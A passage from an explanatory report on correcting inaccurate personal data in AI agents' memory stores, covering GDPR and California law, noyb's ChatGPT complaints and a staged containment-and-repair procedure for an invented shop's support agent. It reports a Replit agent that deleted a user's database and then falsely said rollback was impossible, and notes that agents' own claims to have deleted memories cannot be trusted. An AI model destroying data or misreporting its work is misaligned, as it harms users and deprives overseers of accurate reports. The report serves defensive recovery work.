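- **Ireland, general guidance:** Data Protection Commission's *What can I do if I find that personal data held about* explains that rectification applies to "factually inaccurate" data and gives a wrong address or date of birth as an example. This fits the claim that customer 204 contested a payment better than a prediction about her future behaviour.
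- **Ireland, AI agents:** Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) deals only with using personal data to train models. The Commission (DPC) is still assessing other issues with agents.

The DPC had also discussed the launch of AI agents with five companies, according to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. The only common problem the DPC found was a lack of transparency and clarity, including about how the AI used personal data.

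### noyb's complaints about ChatGPT

The privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes the first, filed with Austria's regulator in April 2024. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as noyb's founder, Max Schrems.

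According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it couldn't correct the data. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. OpenAI also failed to disclose what data it held about him and where it came from. OpenAI replied again in June 2024, but noyb still considered the response incomplete.

OpenAI introduced a form for requesting the removal of personal data as criticism of ChatGPT grew. In *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*, The Decoder expected the form to limit the damage without solving the problem.

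Austria's regulator decided in September 2024 that Austria should not handle the complaint alone. By January 2025, the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish DPC. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed the case as pending in late 2025, and it is unclear whether the DPC has since decided it.

The second complaint concerns a much more serious falsehood. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian user, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, it described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill the third. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that the invented story included his real home town and the correct number and gender of his children.

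In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to stop it producing inaccurate results. It also suggested a fine. By then, ChatGPT searched the internet when asked about a person and no longer repeated the murder story. But noyb argues that false data could remain inside the model and that nobody can be sure of removing it without retraining the entire model.

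The DPC took over this case too. The last entry in noyb's log is from June 2025, and the case was still pending on 24 November 2026, so there is no ruling yet on whether blocking a statement or adding web search satisfies the GDPR.

### Why a stored profile is easier to correct

ChatGPT generated these statements from its weights, which don't contain a separate record for each person. The story about Holmen may never have existed anywhere before ChatGPT wrote it. OpenAI can block certain answers, supply better information through a web search or train the model further, but it can't correct an individual record about him in the weights.

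The shop can correct the note about customer 204. The profile is stored in a known location under a customer number, and an employee can edit the sentence in a minute. Even if OpenAI's technical argument succeeded, the shop couldn't use it to defend leaving the note in place. The shop would face a similar difficulty only if it had also fine-tuned a model on the profiles.

There is also less doubt that the profile counts as personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen asks whether every false statement a model generates about an identifiable person is personal data, and suggests that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A note in a customer's file appears factual, and A treats it as fact.

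Blocking only A's output wouldn't solve the problem, because A could still use the "disputes payments" note when deciding whether to ask the customer for proof. noyb argues that the GDPR applies as much to internal data as to shared data. A warning that the agent can make mistakes wouldn't replace a correction either. In 2024, a task force of European regulators concluded that warnings about ChatGPT's reliability were useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

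### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would not, as published, rewrite the duties on accuracy, rectification, restriction or notifying recipients. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. Among other things, it would revise the definition of personal data and the rules on automated decisions and AI training, and make it easier to refuse abusive requests for access to data.

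In *115th Plenary meeting* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national regulators, announced a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor on the proposal. The two bodies supported simplification but raised key concerns. In February 2026 the package was still a proposal and had not changed the shop's duties. The shop should check any final law for amendments made during negotiations.

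### California's right to correct

Californians have been able to ask businesses to correct inaccurate personal information since January 2023, under an amendment to the California Consumer Privacy Act. The main differences from the GDPR are:

| Question | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Most organisations that handle personal data | For-profit businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds |
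| How long does a business have? | One month, plus up to two more | 45 days, plus up to 45 more |
| Are inferences covered? | Yes, if they relate to an identifiable person | Yes, if the business uses them to build a consumer profile |
| Is there a duty to correct without a request? | Yes | Not under the right to correct |
| Who else must the business contact? | Recipients of the data, with exceptions | Service providers and contractors that hold the data |
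| What about backups? | No specific exemption | The business can wait until it restores or next uses the backup |

A California business considers all the circumstances when deciding whether disputed information is accurate, and can ask the customer for evidence. It can delete the information instead of correcting it if deletion doesn't harm the customer or if she agrees to it. Deletion would probably help customer 204, since the note only makes refunds harder for her to get.

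California's regulations also require businesses to take measures to keep corrected information correct. The shop should therefore check that its next consolidation job doesn't restore the note from old conversations. A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, so California's definition isn't limited to databases.

### Erasure from logs and backups

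An append-only log or a backup can preserve the false note after the shop corrects the profile. The GDPR has no general exemption for either. It limits how long a controller can keep data that identifies people, but it also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, which may involve keeping some history.

Suppose the audit log reads "On day 4, version B wrote 'disputes payments' in profile 204." That entry accurately records what B did, even though the note was false. *Nowak* supports this distinction, since a wrong exam answer still accurately records what the candidate wrote. The shop might need the log to explain why A asked the customer for proof, but it should keep the log out of A's searches, limit which employees can read it and set a date for deleting it.

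The shop can reduce what remains in several ways:

| Method | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes the personal text but keeps a record of the change | Changing the text may break a log's integrity checks |
| Key deletion | Makes encrypted text unreadable by destroying its key | Unencrypted copies and copies of the key may survive |
| Limited retention | Deletes old logs and backups on a schedule | The text remains until the deadline |

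Redaction is easier if the personal text never enters the permanent log. The log can contain each entry's number, writer and time, while a separate table holds the text. Deleting the text then leaves the log's sequence intact. Keeping an ordinary hash of the text would be risky, because someone could guess a phrase such as "disputes payments", compute its hash and see whether it matched.

Deleting an encryption key can also remove more than the false note. If the shop encrypts everything about customer 204 with one key, destroying that key also removes her address and legitimate preferences. Using a separate key for each entry avoids this but gives the shop more keys to manage.

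The shop might delete each nightly backup after 30 days. If it deletes the note on 10 June, the last backup containing the note will be gone by 10 July. Restoring one of those backups before then would bring the note back, so the shop needs a list, kept separately from the backups, of entries to delete again. The list needs only entry numbers, which avoids making another copy of the false claim.

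European regulators differ on backups. The UK regulator accepts that data can remain in a backup for a while after it is deleted from live systems, provided the organisation puts it "beyond use" and tells the person what will happen to it. Denmark's regulator expects organisations to delete the data from backups where technically possible, and otherwise to delete it again after restoring a backup. The shop shouldn't assume that a retention period accepted in one country is acceptable everywhere.

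Blockchains make this conflict worse because many organisations share them and none can easily edit them. In a 2025 draft, the EDPB wrote that technical impossibility does not excuse failing to comply with the GDPR. It has since adopted final guidelines after a public consultation, according to Europrivacy. The shop has less reason to claim that deletion is impossible, because it controls its own log and can redesign it. France's regulator wrote in 2018 that deleting keys could bring blockchain data close to erasure, but it did not treat key deletion as automatically equivalent to erasure.

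The shop can also put less into its logs. For a component that several services share, such as a language model, AEPD recommends recording where a request came from and its type, but not its content. Each service can keep the content it needs in its own log, with its own deletion date. AEPD also asks whether an agent needs personal data about past customers to handle future cases. For example, the shop's agent can keep a lesson about duplicate charges without keeping customer 204's name.

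### Acting before anyone complains

Under the GDPR, the shop has to act once it knows that B wrote false profiles, even if no customer has complained. The duty of accuracy in Article 5 applies without a request, unlike the right to rectification in Article 16 and the one-month deadline. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) relies on Article 5(1)(d) in the Holmen case. Customers may never see their profiles, so waiting for complaints would leave most of the false notes in use.

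The shop has to take every reasonable step, which may not mean reading all 5,000 of B's entries immediately. It should look first for false claims that affect refunds, fraud checks or access to an account, and hide suspicious ones while it checks them. It should also look for copies that A made. The accuracy duty doesn't automatically require the shop to delete everything B wrote, because that could remove accurate information that customers rely on.

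Correcting a profile doesn't undo decisions an agent has already based on it. If A refused customer 204 a refund because of the note, the shop should reconsider the refusal. Article 22 further protects people from solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. AEPD describes these as decisions that could significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Closing a customer's account might qualify, but asking for one extra document probably wouldn't.

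The shop should also consider whether B's release caused a personal data breach. A breach can include a security failure that accidentally alters or destroys accurate data, though it is debatable whether an ordinary software fault counts. If there was a breach, the shop must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The shop must also tell affected customers if the risk to them is high.

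## In what order should an operator contain, repair and test the memory?

An operator should stop the memory store from changing before investigating it, and restart automatic maintenance last. The table shows the steps in order for the invented shop, after it has withdrawn version B and sent all traffic to version A. Experiments support several of these steps individually, but the full sequence is a recommendation.

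| Step | Why it comes at this point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop consolidation, then other writes | Entries could change during the investigation | Recommendation |
| 2. Preserve evidence | The repair will alter or remove it | Recommendation |
| 3. Limit what A can read | Customers are still asking about refunds | Experiments on retrieval filters and on reads during updates |
| 4. Choose a restore point | Even a selective repair needs earlier values to go back to | Recommendation |
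| 5. Repair | The shop now has a stable store and a copy of it | Experiments on individual methods |
| 6. Test | Removing entries may not correct A's answers | Experiments on individual tests |
| 7. Reopen in stages | New entries could bring the error back | Recommendation |

If A is already paying refunds in error, the shop should send refund requests to employees immediately, without waiting for step 3.

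### Stop consolidation first

A consolidation job can destroy the evidence an investigation needs. Suppose five of B's entries give a refund period of 60 days and one older entry gives 30. Overnight, the job merges all six, keeps the latest value and saves the result under its own account. The store now has one wrong entry and has lost both the correct figure and the record that B wrote the error. Any list of entry numbers that employees made the day before is also out of date.

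The shop should stop consolidation first, including any running or queued jobs. Ordinary writes by A usually do less damage because many systems add new entries and leave old ones intact. The shop can then stop A from saving memories. A can keep answering customers while the shop logs their original messages for later processing.

The shop should also end any session that was open during the trial. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, deleted a fact from an agent's stored memory while a session was running. The agent revealed the fact in 86–100% of cases, exactly as often as with no deletion, because the session's summaries and plans still contained it.

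### Preserve the evidence

Before changing anything, the shop should copy the memory store, its search index, the session and search logs, and customers' original messages. It should also extend any deletion deadlines, since some services keep the history of a deleted entry for only 48 hours.

The shop should store the copy where neither version of the agent can write to it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which one failure could affect both the main data and the recovery data. The copy will contain personal data, so the shop should restrict access to it and set a deletion date.

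Employees shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them what is recoverable. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how an AI agent from the company Replit deleted a user's production database and then told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered his data.

### Limit what the agent can read

Hiding entries by subject works better here than hiding everything B wrote, which would leave A's 60 wrong entries in use. In the earlier estimate, 2,000 of the new entries concern refunds, including all 400 wrong ones. The shop can quarantine those 2,000, leave the other 23,000 available and temporarily put the 30-day rule in A's prompt.

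Changing a store while agents are reading it can also cause errors. A memory service may answer one search by reading several databases in turn, and if an update happens between those reads, the agent can receive a mixture of old and new information. *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory* (Qiu and Chen, 2026) measured this in the memory system cognee at about 20 searches a second. Without protection, 199 of 12,010 searches returned conflicting information when updates were spaced out, and 284 of 12,010 did when updates came in bursts.

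A lock that made searches and updates take turns eliminated the conflicts, as did a check for whether the store had changed during a search. Both blocked further searches after a failed update. A retry that rebuilt the data restored service in all 80 runs that tested this. The shop could get similar protection by repairing a copy that A can't access and switching A to it only after the whole repair has finished.

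### Choose a restore point

A snapshot can load correctly and still contain the error. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically consistent snapshot may include a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions. Last night's snapshot of the shop's memory store would be consistent but still contain most of the 400 wrong entries.

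*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) notes that a recent restore point may retain corruption, while an older one may discard legitimate later work. Its experiments restored agents from a known point, so they don't show how to find the right restore point.

The shop should look for B's first wrong refund entry and load the snapshot from just before it into a separate copy. It can then ask A, without the temporary rule in its prompt, about a return on day 45. If A approves the refund, the snapshot is too recent or the error has another source.

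An old snapshot also lacks decisions that people have made since. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* proposes that a restore should reapply later deletions and access-rights changes, and should leave the audit history unchanged. The survey doesn't report a test of these requirements.

The shop should compare the restored memory store with its payment records before letting A handle refunds. Ding and colleagues describe research showing that a simple restore can make an agent repeat an action it has already taken. If A paid a £40 refund on day 6 and the restore removes its note of the payment, A might pay it again.

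### Compare the repair options

Each option leaves a different number of wrong entries in the store and loses a different number of sound ones:

| Option | Wrong entries left | Sound entries lost | When it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore to the day before B | 0 | 24,600 | The team notices within hours, or the errors are too varied to find |
| Delete everything B wrote | 60 | 4,660 | A never read B's entries, or most of B's entries are unreliable |
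| Selective repair that finds all 400 | 0 | 0 | The error is specific and employees can check it |
| Selective repair that finds 360 | 40 | 0 | As above, if the shop can keep looking for the rest |

The last two rows assume that an employee reads each suspicious entry before removing it.

The choice between a restore and a deletion depends on how much harm a wrong entry does compared with the loss of a sound one. If leaving a wrong entry is *k* times as harmful as losing a sound one, deleting everything B wrote does as much harm as losing 60*k* + 4,660 sound entries, and the restore does as much as losing 24,600. The restore is therefore less harmful than the deletion when *k* is above about 332. It is less harmful than a selective repair that misses 40 wrong entries, which does 40*k* of harm, when *k* is above 615.

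A wrong refund period might cost the shop £40, while a lost address might send a parcel to the wrong house. The first error is probably not hundreds of times worse than the second, so the restore is a poor choice here. It could be the right choice for an agent that stores medicine doses, where one wrong entry might injure someone. The calculation leaves out the extra staff time that selective repair takes.

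That time is manageable for the shop. At a minute each, employees could read all 2,000 quarantined refund entries in about 33 hours, releasing the accurate ones and correcting the rest. If B had instead garbled unrelated details at random, the errors would not be confined to a subset that employees could read. The shop might then do better to restore the memory store and extract customers' details again from their original messages.

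Wang and colleagues, who developed dependency-guided repair, compared it with two less selective methods on the same 150 cases. Their "full reset" emptied the store, which removes more than returning it to an earlier date.

| Method | Answers corrected | Sound memories kept | Recurrence among corrected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the store | 40.7% | 0% | 19.7% |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 78.9% | 43.1% |
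| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 100% | 26.6% |

Emptying the store removed every faulty memory but corrected fewer than half of the answers, probably because many answers also needed information from sound memories. The selective method did much better, but it started with the faulty memories already identified.

### Keep the agent out of its own repair

Telling A to forget the 60-day rule may not remove it. Xie and colleagues found that such requests often delete nothing from the store. The simplest system they tested couldn't delete anything, so it saved the request as another memory. In the shop's case, that would add an entry mentioning 60 days. Another system, LangMem, deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address.

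*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents cleaned up their memories after malicious content was planted in them, using 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. Where the malicious content had been saved, the agents removed or neutralised it 86.3% of the time on average. They kept every required sound entry 62.5% of the time, and did both only 56.1% of the time. Someone who checked only whether the malicious content had gone would therefore have missed many cases in which sound entries were damaged or lost.

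The team judged success by comparing the stored memories before and after the cleanup, and did not accept an agent's claim to have deleted something as evidence. The shop should do the same.

Employees should run the repair with database commands or a separate tool, and preview the changes before applying them. *memorywire* (2026) describes a recovery tool with a dry-run mode that lists each planned action without carrying it out. The tool can remove memories from untrusted sources and quarantine suspicious ones from trusted sources. By default, an operator can restore any memory the tool removes.

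### Test the repaired store

The shop should write its tests and pass marks before it sees any results, so that nobody is tempted to lower the standard to fit them. It needs at least these four tests:

| Test | What the shop does | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries still retrievable | Searches the store, index, summaries and caches directly | None of the known wrong entries, and none in a random sample |
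| Sound entries kept | Compares the repaired store with the preserved copy | Every difference has a recorded reason |
| Answers corrected | Asks A about sample orders | A applies the 30-day rule every time |
| Recurrence | Repeats the questions in new sessions, after new writes and after consolidation | The 60 days do not return |

A program can do most of the second test, because 24,600 of the 25,000 new entries should be unchanged. Employees need to read only the entries that differ.

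For the third test, the sample orders should include returns between days 31 and 60, because only those show which rule A is using. The shop must also remove the temporary rule from A's prompt before testing. With that rule in place, A could answer correctly even if wrong entries remained in the memory store.

If the fault recurs in 26.6% of cases, the rate Wang and colleagues measured, a recurrence test with ten different cases has about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. At a recurrence rate of 1%, the shop would need about 300 cases for the same chance.

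Running these cases once may not be enough, because the error could return later. *When Unlearning Fails* (2026), which studies deletion in networks of agents that keep learning, measures current leakage and the later return of deleted behaviour separately. The shop should report the two results separately too.

### Why a successful task can hide a deleted fact

A deleted fact can still influence an agent that completes its task correctly and never mentions the fact. In one test, Yao and colleagues removed a user's revoked preference from its source and searched the agent's replies for the original wording. The wording never appeared, but the agent acted on the preference in 80% of episodes. Its own summary had restated the preference in other words.

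Telling the agent to forget the information seemed to work when the team asked one question related to the task. But when they asked six different questions designed to draw the information out, the agent revealed it every time.

Ordinary searches can also miss information that survives deletion. *MemCut* (2026) tested whether a model could recover a deleted secret when researchers gave it the surviving evidence directly. In one system, ordinary search missed 5–9% of the recoverable cases before any deletion, 39–42% after the first stage of deletion, and 76–82% after a broader cleanup. The cleanup made the evidence harder for an ordinary search to find but left it in the store, where a differently worded question could still retrieve it.

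The shop should therefore compare A's decisions as well as its words. Yao and colleagues' standard is that the agent should behave as if it had never received the deleted information, and *AfterDeleteBench* tests this by including a matched agent that never received it. The shop can approximate that agent by giving A a copy of the memory store from before the trial. A should make the same refund decisions with that copy as with the repaired store, but give different answers about addresses that customers changed during the trial, since those changes are real.

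An agent that never used its memory could pass some of these tests. The survey therefore proposes a further condition, *U* ≥ *u*min > *U*₀, where *U* is the agent's score on tasks that need memory, *U*₀ is its score with memory switched off, and *u*min is the pass mark. If A gets 35 of 100 such tasks right without memory, it could meet a pass mark of 30 without using its memory, but meeting a pass mark of 90 would show that the memory still works.

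### Reopen in stages

The shop should bring functions back in roughly the reverse order, starting with those that change the least:

1. A reads the repaired store for 5% of conversations but saves nothing.
2. A reads it for all conversations.
3. A starts saving again, and the shop processes the messages it logged during the pause.
4. Consolidation runs once on a copy, and employees check the result before allowing it on the live store.

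During the third stage, the shop could hold any new entry about refund periods for review. Blocking the exact words "60 days" would be easier but would miss paraphrases. AfterDeleteBench's exact-match filter also misses paraphrases, and it cannot remove information already in memory.

If A gives even one customer 60 days at any stage, the shop should stop writes again and find out why. It should repeat the tests for at least 60 days after withdrawing B, because parcels delivered at the end of the trial stay within the disputed period until then. The survey also proposes following repaired systems through later updates to see whether faults recur.

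### Prepare before the next trial

The shop could have avoided much of this work by giving B its own branch of the memory store, which would have kept the refund error out of A's entries. Each customer should stay with one version throughout the trial, so she doesn't have to repeat to A what she told B.

Employees would then review B's entries before merging any into the main store. B wrote about 500 a day, which would take more than eight hours to read at a minute each. If B handled 5% of traffic instead of 20%, the review would take about two hours. The shop could save more time by letting a program merge addresses that match the customer's own message. General rules need a person's approval because a single one can affect every customer.

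Like a trial branch, Rekal's delayed sharing and the separate output store in Anthropic's Dreams let people review memory before it is used more widely. Neither is evidence of how well such a branch would work for a support agent.

The shop should also keep customers' messages in a record that agents can't edit, and delete them only under its deletion rules. Jarmak describes a design in which software extracts memories from such a record into a separate store, labelling each with its source and the version of the extraction software. If B's extraction is faulty, the shop can rebuild the memories from the record.

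Finally, the shop should rehearse the recovery. An employee could plant 20 wrong entries in a copy of the store and let A read from and write to that copy for a day. Colleagues who don't know which entries are wrong would then carry out the full procedure. The shop can record how many of the wrong entries they find, how many correct entries they lose and how long the work takes.

Database teams set two targets for such exercises. The recovery-point objective is how much recent data they can accept losing, measured in time, and the recovery-time objective is how long the service can be unavailable. The shop might set the first at one day and the second at four hours.

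Jarmak recommends stating what a recovery should achieve before causing a fault, then interrupting the work at several points to check whether the recovery achieves it. *MemTxn* (2026) used a related approach, applying four types of lasting fault to 68 stored histories and conversations.

A rehearsal should use the shop's own combination of software, because a good result with a different combination is weak evidence of how the shop's own recovery will go. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the memory system A-MEM with GPT-5.5 achieved a full selective repair in 93.3% of cases under one agent framework and 24.0% under another.
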